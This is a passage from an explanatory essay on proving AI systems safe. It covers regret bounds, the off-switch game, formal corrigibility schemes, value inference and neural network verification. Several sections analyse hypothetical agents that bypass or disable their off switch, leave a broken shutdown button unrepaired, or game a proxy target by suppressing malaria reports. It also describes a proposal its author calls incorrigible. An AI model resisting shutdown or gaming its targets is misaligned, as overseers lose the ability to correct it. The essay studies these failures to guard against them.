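The choice in step 2 is optimistic, because nature may have worse options that it has not used yet. The agent learns about such an option if nature uses it, and otherwise doesn't need to know about it. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n enlargements, and each adds at most about n to the regret. Each of the other T/n blocks adds about √n. The total is about n log n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes it grow like T^(2/3), apart from logarithms.

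A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes have contradicted the ellipsoid strongly enough, which reduces the regret to about √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret over a million rounds is then 1,000 instead of 10,000. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than constant and logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which are already known to have that limit. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves and that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to √T.

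Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, which is a natural case in practice. Another is to let the actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which learning is hard even though an agent that knows the hypothesis can easily find its best action.

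### Regret that grows with the distance from the truth

Learning theorists more often handle nonrealizable problems with agnostic guarantees. One kind has the form

regret ≤ (a term that grows more slowly than T) + d·T

where d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis. If d is 0.02, the agent may lose 0.02 per step for ever, or 20,000 over a million steps. This is a reasonable result when some hypothesis is nearly right everywhere. But Appel and Kosoy object that the bound typically requires a good approximation in every state, while realistic models fail outside particular regions. A model of driving that is accurate on dry roads and wrong on ice has a large d even if the car rarely meets ice. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be precise about dry roads and leave open what happens on ice, although the agent must then plan for the worst on ice.

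Another kind of agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy in a given list. For bandits, the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. A list with one policy for each combination of 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion policies, so a bound of this form is useless for roughly the first trillion rounds. In some reinforcement learning problems, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the worst-case value partly to avoid this result.

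Kosoy has shown that the first kind of guarantee fits within infra-Bayesianism. The construction replaces each hypothesis μ with a vaguer one, in which nature may choose any environment μ′ but the agent receives an extra d(μ, μ′) in reward. Nature then gains by departing from μ only if this lowers the agent's reward by more than d(μ, μ′). Learning these vaguer hypotheses is equivalent to learning the original ones agnostically, so the choice between the two approaches depends largely on which kind of vagueness suits the problem.

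### How much the guarantees achieve

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees proved for infra-Bayesian agents were pretty weak, though he thought the theory might plausibly bring researchers closer to better ones. In his main example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Suppose that bad weather costs 1 per day, good weather costs nothing and touching the stove costs 0.1. If the agent's only true hypothesis is that any weather may occur, the best it can guarantee is a cost of 1 per day. If the weather is good on half the days, the agent can touch the stove every day and still have negative regret, because its average cost of 0.6 is below 1. Matolcsi found it strange that good weather could cancel a guarantee about the stove.

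Kosoy agreed that the regret bound permits this, but she did not expect a natural algorithm to do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the data and follows the best policy under that hypothesis, so it touches the stove only if the best policy under some plausible hypothesis includes doing so. She looked for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour, and tentatively suggested that none may be possible for an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses, because touching the stove might always have some undiscovered benefit. Matolcsi accepted that the problem might be unavoidable.

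More specific hypotheses help. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that half the days are fine, the agent must bring its average cost down to nearly 0.5, so it can rarely touch the stove. But this requires a good model of the weather, and the theory was meant for agents that lack one. The newer papers define regret in the same way, so Matolcsi's objection still applies despite their better rates and faster algorithms.

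Worst-case reasoning can also make an agent too pessimistic. A hypothesis under which everyone is doomed whatever the agent does has no effect on its choices, since no action causes regret. But if a hypothesis leaves open whether a meteor will strike tomorrow, the agent plans as if it will and may abandon its long-term plans. The designer must decide which uncertainties to express as separate hypotheses, each with a weight, and which to leave open within a hypothesis.

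Byrnes doubts that human-level learning algorithms with strong formal guarantees exist. He can picture a regret bound for a bandit, but not for a system that has to discover new concepts when nobody knows in advance what they are or how hard they will be to find. Kosoy replied that people can prove a theorem about all cases without imagining each one, and that AlphaGo's programmers did not foresee its strategies either. She also repeated her argument against Shah that learning algorithms as general as today's must rely on fairly simple assumptions about the world, and cited the human brain as further evidence.

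Byrnes answered that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo. He also expected that any such proof for a human-level system would first have to show that the system was trying to do what its designers intended, so the alignment problem would be solved before the regret bound was finished. Kosoy thought this first step would itself be a kind of performance guarantee. Her argument gives a reason to look for a theorem, but an algorithm can succeed without there being a short proof that it does.

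The size of realistic environments is a more immediate difficulty. Twenty objects that can each be in ten conditions have 10²⁰ joint states. For an environment that large, Appel and Kosoy's bound for reinforcement learning gives no guarantee until the agent has completed more than 10⁶⁰ episodes, even ignoring constants. A useful hypothesis class would have to exploit structure, such as the fact that most objects affect only a few others. Kosoy has said that even without open hypotheses, efficient algorithms with guarantees exist only for poor classes, such as environments with few states, and cannot exist for some very rich ones, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit. She expected some class in between to be both rich enough to be useful and small enough to learn, but could only speculate about what it was.

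## Which property would the proof have to establish?

A proof establishes only the property in its specification, and low regret is benign only if the reward tracks what people want. Researchers have proposed several properties that might come closer to benign behaviour, including serving people's preferences while still unsure what they are, and accepting correction. Kosoy's more ambitious proposal is a system that uses a mathematical theory of what an agent is to infer its user's values.

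### Serving preferences the system is unsure of

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants AI to be "provably beneficial". In his approach, the machine aims to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats people's behaviour as evidence of them.

The simplest theorem of this kind, which Russell helped to prove, concerns an off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can take an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

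- Act at once, bypassing the off switch. This yields U.
- Switch itself off. This yields 0.
- Defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The human either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A faultless human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6.

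Deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. Such a human allows the action only when U is positive, so deferring yields max(U, 0). This is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least as high as that of either alternative. It is strictly higher if the robot thinks the action might be good but might also be bad. The robot gains from the switch because the human's decision gives it information.

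People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e = 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

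The robot also has less incentive to defer as it becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10 and sees a 1% chance that it is worth −10. Acting then has an expected value of 9.8 and deferring has one of 9.9 − 10e, where e is the human's error rate, so deferring is no longer better once the human errs 1% of the time. A larger possible loss restores the incentive to defer. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −10, deferring is best until the human errs almost half the time.

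Justified confidence is harmless, and the theorem assumes that the robot's confidence is justified, because U follows the same distribution that the robot believes in. Suppose instead that the true odds are still 60 to 40, but the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting yields 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it bypasses the switch. People want a switch for cases like this, where the robot is overconfident, because acting actually yields 2 and deferring would have yielded 5.5.

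Later versions of the game keep this dependence on the robot's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the game for a human who is not always rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The signalling model assumes that both players know the prior, which is unlikely in practice.

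### Accepting correction

A robot in the off-switch game defers only while it expects to gain from doing so. Soares and colleagues looked for something firmer in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent that accepts shutdown even if its goal is wrong, and they set out five requirements, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates roughly as follows:

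- The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
- Any successors or sub-agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- It otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The 2015 paper tried to do this by adjusting the agent's utility function. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent gains by disabling the button, and if shutdown is worth 12, it gains by pressing the button itself. At exactly 10 it does neither, but only because it is indifferent. If repairing a broken button would lower its utility by 0.01, the agent leaves it broken. It also has no reason to give a successor a button.

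According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, indifference was the best the 2015 scheme could achieve. They get the same result in their own game by replacing the human with a random event unrelated to U. The robot then never strictly prefers to leave the decision to the button.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that satisfy all five requirements and a sixth. It also describes an agent that provably satisfies all six but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like, so the list is incomplete.

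Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements in every environment of a certain type. In these environments, shutdown yields zero reward for ever, some catastrophes yield positive reward, and one action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any normal reward. An agent that maximises total reward has every reason to take that action and none to shut down. His alternative is to give the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

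1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the world serves a list of other goals.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ that differ enough for the higher priorities to win any conflict. One condition is

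α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

Suppose B is 10 and the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1. Waiting instead of acting raises the first score by 2, which is worth 200 points. Acting could gain at most 120 points on truthfulness, 50 on impact and 20 on usefulness, for a total of 190. Waiting leaves the switch as it was, so acting can't gain points on the second score. The agent therefore waits, even for a human who chooses at random.

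This makes Nayebi's agent more obedient than the robot in the off-switch game, but not necessarily more beneficial. With the earlier odds and a human who errs half the time, the agent waits, which yields an average of 1, while acting would have yielded 2. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can have either without the other. To guarantee that the human does not lose on average, he also assumes that she switches the agent off whenever her information implies that its action is worse than shutdown, and that shutdown has an expected value of at least zero. Even then, he guarantees only an average outcome of at least zero, which an idle machine could also achieve if shutdown is worth zero.

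The proof of deference is short because the specification rewards deference directly. The weighted sum is still a single number, and the one-round game avoids the earlier impossibility partly because it has no action that overwrites rewards. Most of the difficulty is getting a real system to maximise these scores.

Nayebi has a theorem about systems that do so only approximately. Let ε₁ be the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best weighted sum, and let ε₂ be the largest error in its learned version of that sum in any situation. The probability that it fails to wait, lies or breaks the low-impact rule is at most

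C(ε₁ + 4ε₂)

where C depends on the weights. In the example, C is about 0.32 if a constant that describes the low-impact penalty is ½. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 1.6%. If the learned sum could be off by 1 in even one situation, on a scale of several hundred points, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Developers cannot establish such a small maximum error by testing, because they would have to check every situation.

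Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. He reports in his summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, that the bound on the failure probability grows only in proportion to the errors. A commenter objected that an agent with strictly ranked goals would in practice consider only the top one, since it could nearly always raise its chances on that goal slightly. Nayebi replied that his four safety scores are tests of a single step, and that waiting is certain to pass the top one. The commenter accepted this but thought it would be hard to train a real AI to be so short-sighted about safety.

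The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker can rewrite the agent. No algorithm can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, but Nayebi shows that auditors can efficiently check a given agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps.

### Values about things that nobody observes

Nayebi defines a message as true if it matches the actual state of the world and what the agent observed. In a small game, the designer can look up the state. But if an AI reports that a bridge is sound, whoever trains the truthfulness score has to know whether it is. If bridge inspectors supply the labels, the AI may learn to say what inspectors believe.

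The off-switch game has a similar gap. The human in the game knows what the action is worth to her, but a real person can judge only the consequences she knows about. If an action secretly harms someone, she may have no reason to press the off switch.

People care about things that neither they nor an AI will observe, but in AIXI and most of reinforcement learning, utility depends only on the agent's observations. If an AI meant to reduce malaria were given the number of reported cases as its target, it could succeed by suppressing reports. The target could instead be the expected number of actual cases, given everything the AI has observed. This requires a prior that links reports to actual cases, and if nobody ever checks the actual cases, no data can correct a mistake in that link.

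The designer also has to describe malaria in terms that the AI will still use after it has learned more. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might discover that the best theory of the world contains only quantum fields. It would then need a translation between fields and paperclips. Researchers call this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a theory.

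In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel respond by defining values over computations instead of physical objects or observations. Brains, markets and weather systems carry out computations, and we can describe these without deciding what the universe is made of. A physicalist agent cares about which computations the universe runs and what they output. If suffering is a kind of computation, the agent can care about suffering it doesn't observe. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this also makes it easy to define what it means for two agents to have the same values, because all physicalist agents assign value to the same set of possibilities. Agents that value their own observations don't share such a set, because each agent has different observations.

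The theory needs a rule for deciding whether the universe is running a program, and Kosoy and Appel use one they call the bridge transform. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, a hypothesis predicts what the physical world would look like in either case. The probability that the program is running is at least the total variation distance between the two predictions. For example, if a lamp would be on with probability 0.7 when the output is 0 and 0.2 when it is 1, the program is running with probability at least 0.5. The program is certainly running if the predictions have no outcome in common, while nothing shows that it is running if they are identical.

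The agent uses the same rule to find itself. In Kosoy's example on AXRP, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two possible outputs of its own source code when the input is a red room: lifting its left hand or lifting its right. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the universe is running the agent's code with that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see the room.

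This avoids a weakness of agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses describe the agent's own observations. Such an agent gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that physics changes if every pixel of its camera goes black, because the hypothesis is simple to state in terms of observations. A person would not expect covering a camera to change the laws of physics. A physicalist agent gives the hypothesis little weight, because the condition that every pixel is black is very complicated to state in terms of particles.

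The theory requires a strong philosophical commitment, that only computations matter. This implies that a perfect simulation of a forest is worth as much as a forest. Kosoy accepts this, but many people would not, and the theory cannot express what they value.

### The monotonicity principle

The original theory has a stranger consequence, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. An additional program running in the universe can never make a physicalist agent worse off. The agent can therefore value a happy person's life, but it cannot prefer that a life of pure misery not happen.

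This follows from how the theory handles uncertainty. A description of the world in terms of atoms may reveal computations that one in terms of tables and chairs leaves out, and there may always be an even finer description. The agent can therefore be sure that a program is running, but never that it is not. It also plans for the worst case, like all infra-Bayesian agents. If it preferred a program not to run, the worst case would be that the program runs anyway, so the preference could never affect its choices.

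In the theory's early form, an agent that cares only about its own experiences treats death as the worst outcome, and extra copies of itself never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this works against getting a selfish agent to shut down, so it conflicts with the goal of corrigibility. They suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, that people who seem to prefer death to some lives may instead give some probability to an afterlife, or that one could accept the principle. About a year later, in a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

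*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version keeps only the possibilities in which as few computations run as the physical hypothesis allows, plus any other possibilities needed to make the result consistent. An agent can then believe that a program is not running and prefer that it not run.

Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in their original work but called it an easy way out. They noted that a more detailed description of the world would no longer always give the agent more precise beliefs about which programs run, and they expected this to interfere with learning. Kosoy now thinks the solution to the monotonicity problem seems satisfactory. A regret bound for agents with the new transform would be better evidence, but the original theory did not have one either.

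### Inferring values from behaviour

An AI that has a way to express values must still learn which values its user has. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences, because any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. In the off-switch game, a human who blocks every action worth −10 might be a rational person who dislikes those actions, or she might like them and always do the opposite of what she wants. She might also have no preferences and just follow a rule. Observing more of her behaviour would not settle which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because the absurd ones can be as simple as the sensible one.

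The off-switch robot learns from the human only because the model assumes that she is at least roughly rational. Kosoy's answer is to build a similar assumption into a measure of agency. She gives each possible goal a score for how well it explains a policy:

score = (length of the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the policy) − (length of the description of the goal and the prior)

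A policy is an agent to the extent that some goal gets a high score, and the highest-scoring goals are candidates for the goal it pursues. Suppose a chess player's policy takes a million bits to write down. The goal of winning takes 1,000 bits to describe, and no program shorter than 500,000 bits wins as often as the player does, so this goal scores 500,000 − 1,000 = 499,000. The goal of making exactly this player's moves scores about zero, because the goal and the shortest program that achieves it each take about a million bits. The goal of losing scores below zero, because a tiny program that always resigns loses at least as often as the player does.

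The measure excludes the absurd explanations, but only on the assumption that agents are good at pursuing their goals. It does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who considered what can be inferred from behaviour without that assumption. It could also count a person's predictable errors as part of what she wants.

The current definition also has a technical flaw, because it sets no limit on computing time. A short program that searches every possible game of chess therefore counts as a better player than any human, and the goal of winning would get a low score even for a world champion. Kosoy expects a realistic version to take computing time into account and regards this one as a toy model.

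Kosoy also conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent determines its utility function, at least locally and apart from the choice of zero and unit. A reader pointed out that changing the utility of situations the agent never enters would not affect what it does. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may be true. The objection matters because a powerful AI could bring about situations that its user has never had to choose between.

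A more basic objection is that people don't have utility functions at all. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is good for people is already treating them as having reasonably well-defined values. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person turns out to be better described as several agents with different goals, she would extend the theory.

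### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy combines these ideas in a proposal called Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation. The AI would pursue its user's goals better than the user can. In outline, it does the following for each hypothesis about the universe:

1. Use the bridge transform to determine which computations the universe is running.
2. Use the measure of agency to find the agents among them.
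3. Identify the user by cause and effect. For example, the AI might start up in a room where one person reads everything it writes and it watches her through a camera. No other agent should have such a close two-way connection to it.
4. Take the user's program as it was before the AI began to influence her, and infer her utility function from it.

The AI then chooses the policy that does best by these utility functions, averaged over its hypotheses. Step 4 removes a reason to manipulate the user, because changing her later does not change the AI's goal. The AI would have an advantage over her because it could run more computations. This describes the goal, and Kosoy hopes researchers will find a practical algorithm that approximates it.

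She would like to prove that the AI approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The property uses the user's beliefs, rather than more accurate ones, because a rational user can judge an AI only by the beliefs they hold when they switch it on. An AI that starts from those beliefs can still improve on them as it gathers evidence.

This requires the AI and the user to interpret evidence in compatible ways, which could fail if the AI came to believe that it was in a simulation. Someone in another universe might have a reason to simulate the AI's surroundings to make it act in their interest. An agent like AIXI could find this hypothesis convincing even if its user did not. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, reach similar beliefs. She argues informally that a simulation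 good enough to fool the AI must also contain the user, so the user should find the hypothesis equally plausible. She acknowledges that a crude simulation of the user might be enough to fool the AI, in which case the argument would need repair.

None of this is a theorem yet. The guarantee depends on the agreement conjecture, a better measure of agency, and the user being enough like a physicalist agent. A mistake in step 3 could also make the AI serve the wrong agent, for instance if another one was in the room.

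The proposal also lacks much of what Soares and Nayebi wanted. Kosoy describes an earlier version as inherently incorrigible, because once the AI is confident that it has identified its users and their values, it defers to them only as far as those values require. If it had inferred the wrong values, it would have no separate reason to let anyone correct it. Kosoy hopes that tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger. She is pessimistic about corrigibility itself because she finds the concept unnatural and hard to formalise.

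## Can anything be proved about a trained neural network?

Dewey doubted that theories of ideal agents would fit the systems people train. Another approach is to start with a trained neural network and try to prove something about it. A network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights or parameters, come from training. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output for any given input, without assumptions about its prior or goals. But there are usually far too many possible inputs to check one at a time.

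### Bounds over a region of inputs

In formal verification, engineers choose a region of inputs and a condition on the network's outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region, or to find an input for which it does not.

The simplest method uses interval bounds. Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

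h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the condition to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier computes interval bounds by finding a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in turn. Since h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove the condition because the upper limit is above 1.5.

In fact y never exceeds 1, because h₁ reaches 1 only when x = 1 and h₂ reaches 1 only when x = −1. Interval bounds treat the neurons separately, so they allow for combinations that cannot happen. Verifiers have two remedies:

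- Split the region. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and y is again at most 1.
- Keep x in the bounds. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, so y is at most 1.

In larger networks, bounds that keep x as a variable are usually somewhat loose, so the best verifiers also split the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off. Each neuron that could be either may double the number of cases, so 40 such neurons can produce about a trillion.

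Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far these methods now reach. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the condition in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Four of the benchmarks show the range:

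| Task of the network | Parameters | Condition to prove | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | The advice stays within limits over ranges of distances, angles and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Certifying that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state | 12 of 12 |
| Recognising images (VGG16) | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to some or all of the pixels | 18 of 18 |
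| Recognising images (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

A network's architecture, as well as its size, affects whether a verifier can handle it. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, are harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities together, which makes tight bounds difficult to find. The problems in the last row were also hard by design, since the people who proposed them had removed those that a basic method could solve. But they had also made verification easier by shrinking the transformers to two or three layers and replacing one standard component. The resulting networks label only about 60% of images correctly.

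Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that the tool is reliable, because the proposers had also removed most problems with counterexamples, which are the ones that could expose a faulty verifier. The same tool lost points elsewhere for ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug in it can produce a false proof. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

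Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection. One trained for verification correctly labels 84%, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the correct label for 66% of the images when each colour value may change by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

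A proof about one image covers more inputs than any test could. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants. But these variants all look like the same photograph, and the proof does not apply to other photographs.

The controllers in the table come closest to a proof of safety. They have only two to six inputs, so the verifier can cover every state. It tries to prove that a system in a state marked safe satisfies its safety constraint and stays in such states. The winner proved this for six of the 12 networks and refuted it for the other six. The proofs assume that the engineers' equations for the physical system are right.

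Language is much harder to cover in this way. The main track's only language task uses a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and most are not small variations on a prompt that someone has checked. Some researchers have begun work on verifying large GPT-type models. But a verifier also needs an exact condition on the outputs, and nobody knows how to write one for "harmless".

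### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Someone who knows how a network works may be able to prove something about its behaviour on all inputs without checking each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this with very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

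Each transformer reads four tokens, which are whole numbers from 0 to 63, and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the result with shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points and applied 102 proof strategies. Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy, the share of possible inputs that the transformer gets right.

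They first examined how the networks find the largest number. A component called attention gives each number in the input a weight, and the network copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. If the input is 5, 60, 61, 20, 61 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as 60 and far more than 5 or 20, so the network outputs 61.

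This explanation leads to shorter proofs. Since attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers cannot interfere with the output more than the worst of them could alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, it covers the input 5, 12, 61, 20 by checking inputs that contain 61 and 20, with the remaining positions filled by only 5s or only 12s. The number of cases now grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

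Even shorter proofs put all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst about the group. They also replace some of the network's tables of numbers with simpler approximations and allow for the largest possible error. The average results were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
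| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last two rows splits a quantity into its average and its deviations from that average. The proof can then use the average as it is and has to assume the worst only about the deviations.

All four bounds hold for the same networks, so the gap between 70.2% and 99.9% comes from the proofs, not from mistakes by the networks. Among proofs that relied on the same simplification, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the simplification better. This makes the method a useful test of explanations, because a wrong or vague explanation will not yield a proof that is both short and tight.

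*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations of a network. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and returns a worst-case bound on its performance. They rate the explanation higher if the bound is tighter and takes less computation. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) developed the method further. Gross and colleagues also announced an extension to a transformer that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and has a type of layer their original model lacked.

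The savings increase with longer inputs. With 20 numbers, the exhaustive proof would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The proof that checks three different numbers at a time still takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

The main obstacle to proving things about larger networks is that small errors accumulate. The network computes its attention weights by multiplying several tables of numbers. Replacing the product with a simple approximation causes only a small error. Approximating each table before multiplying would take less computation, but the proof must then allow for the separate errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound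 useless.

If a calculation has 100 errors of up to 0.01 each, they could add up to 1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1 or less. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it can show that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a neural network do not build up from layer to layer. If they are right, better interpretability will not be enough to make proofs about large networks both short and tight.

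The guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy still allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers. A few thousand random tests would estimate the true accuracy more closely, but without certainty. The proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, while a computer rounds them. Gross and colleagues left this gap for later work and expect existing methods to close it.

### How long a theorem about a network has to be

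Jan Leike, who worked with Hutter on AIXI's priors and later led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, raised a more basic objection. He argued that a theorem about a model the size of GPT-3 would take up at least 175 gigabytes, because it would have to specify the model's 175 billion parameters at roughly a byte each.

The compact proofs suggest that this minimum is not the main problem. Each combines a general argument that holds for every network of the same design with a calculation using one network's weights. People can read the argument and leave the calculation to a computer, which can manage a 175-gigabyte file. Verifiers have already proved properties of VGG16 without anyone having to read its 138 million parameters.

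The number of steps matters much more. The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have 8,320 parameters each. The 70.2% proof takes about 250 operations per parameter, the 95.3% proof about 4,000 and the exhaustive one about 17 billion. At 250 operations per parameter, a proof about GPT-3 would take a modern chip seconds, but the ratio would be higher for GPT-3 because the work in these proofs grows with the square of the vocabulary, while the number of parameters grows only in proportion to it. More importantly, nobody understands GPT-3 well enough to write the general argument.

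One reader of Leike's post asked whether a model needs 175 billion parameters to do what GPT-3 does. If a much smaller network could do the same, a theorem about it could be shorter. That would help only if developers used the smaller network, since the proof would not cover the large one. Another reader mentioned machine-checked proofs that certain reinforcement learning algorithms converge. A theorem about an algorithm need not contain trained weights, but applying it to a finished network requires a theory of what training produces.

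Leike's objection therefore rules out a proof that people could read from beginning to end, but not one that a computer checks using a program that people can understand.

### Estimates instead of proofs

If worst-case reasoning exaggerates errors, researchers can try to reason about typical cases instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, looks for "heuristic arguments", which estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without proving a bound.

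They rely on a presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, then revising the estimate. Mathematicians reason this way about unproved claims. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about once in 190 numbers. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is, which doubles the estimate. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring it to about once in 145. This argument gives good reason to expect that such pairs never run out, but it is not a proof.

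Suppose that in the network with two neurons, x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and an alarm sounds when both neurons are above zero. Each is above zero half the time, so the presumption of independence gives the alarm a probability of ¼. The weights show that one neuron receives x and the other −x, so they can never both be above zero, and the revised estimate is 0. For larger networks, one of ARC's methods approximates the values in each layer with a bell-shaped distribution that includes the correlations between neurons, and uses it to calculate the distribution in the next layer.

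The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants such estimates mainly to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a scheme in which a separate detector labels each output as catastrophic or not. Developers search for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, while training the model to make them less likely. This requires estimating probabilities too small to measure by testing.

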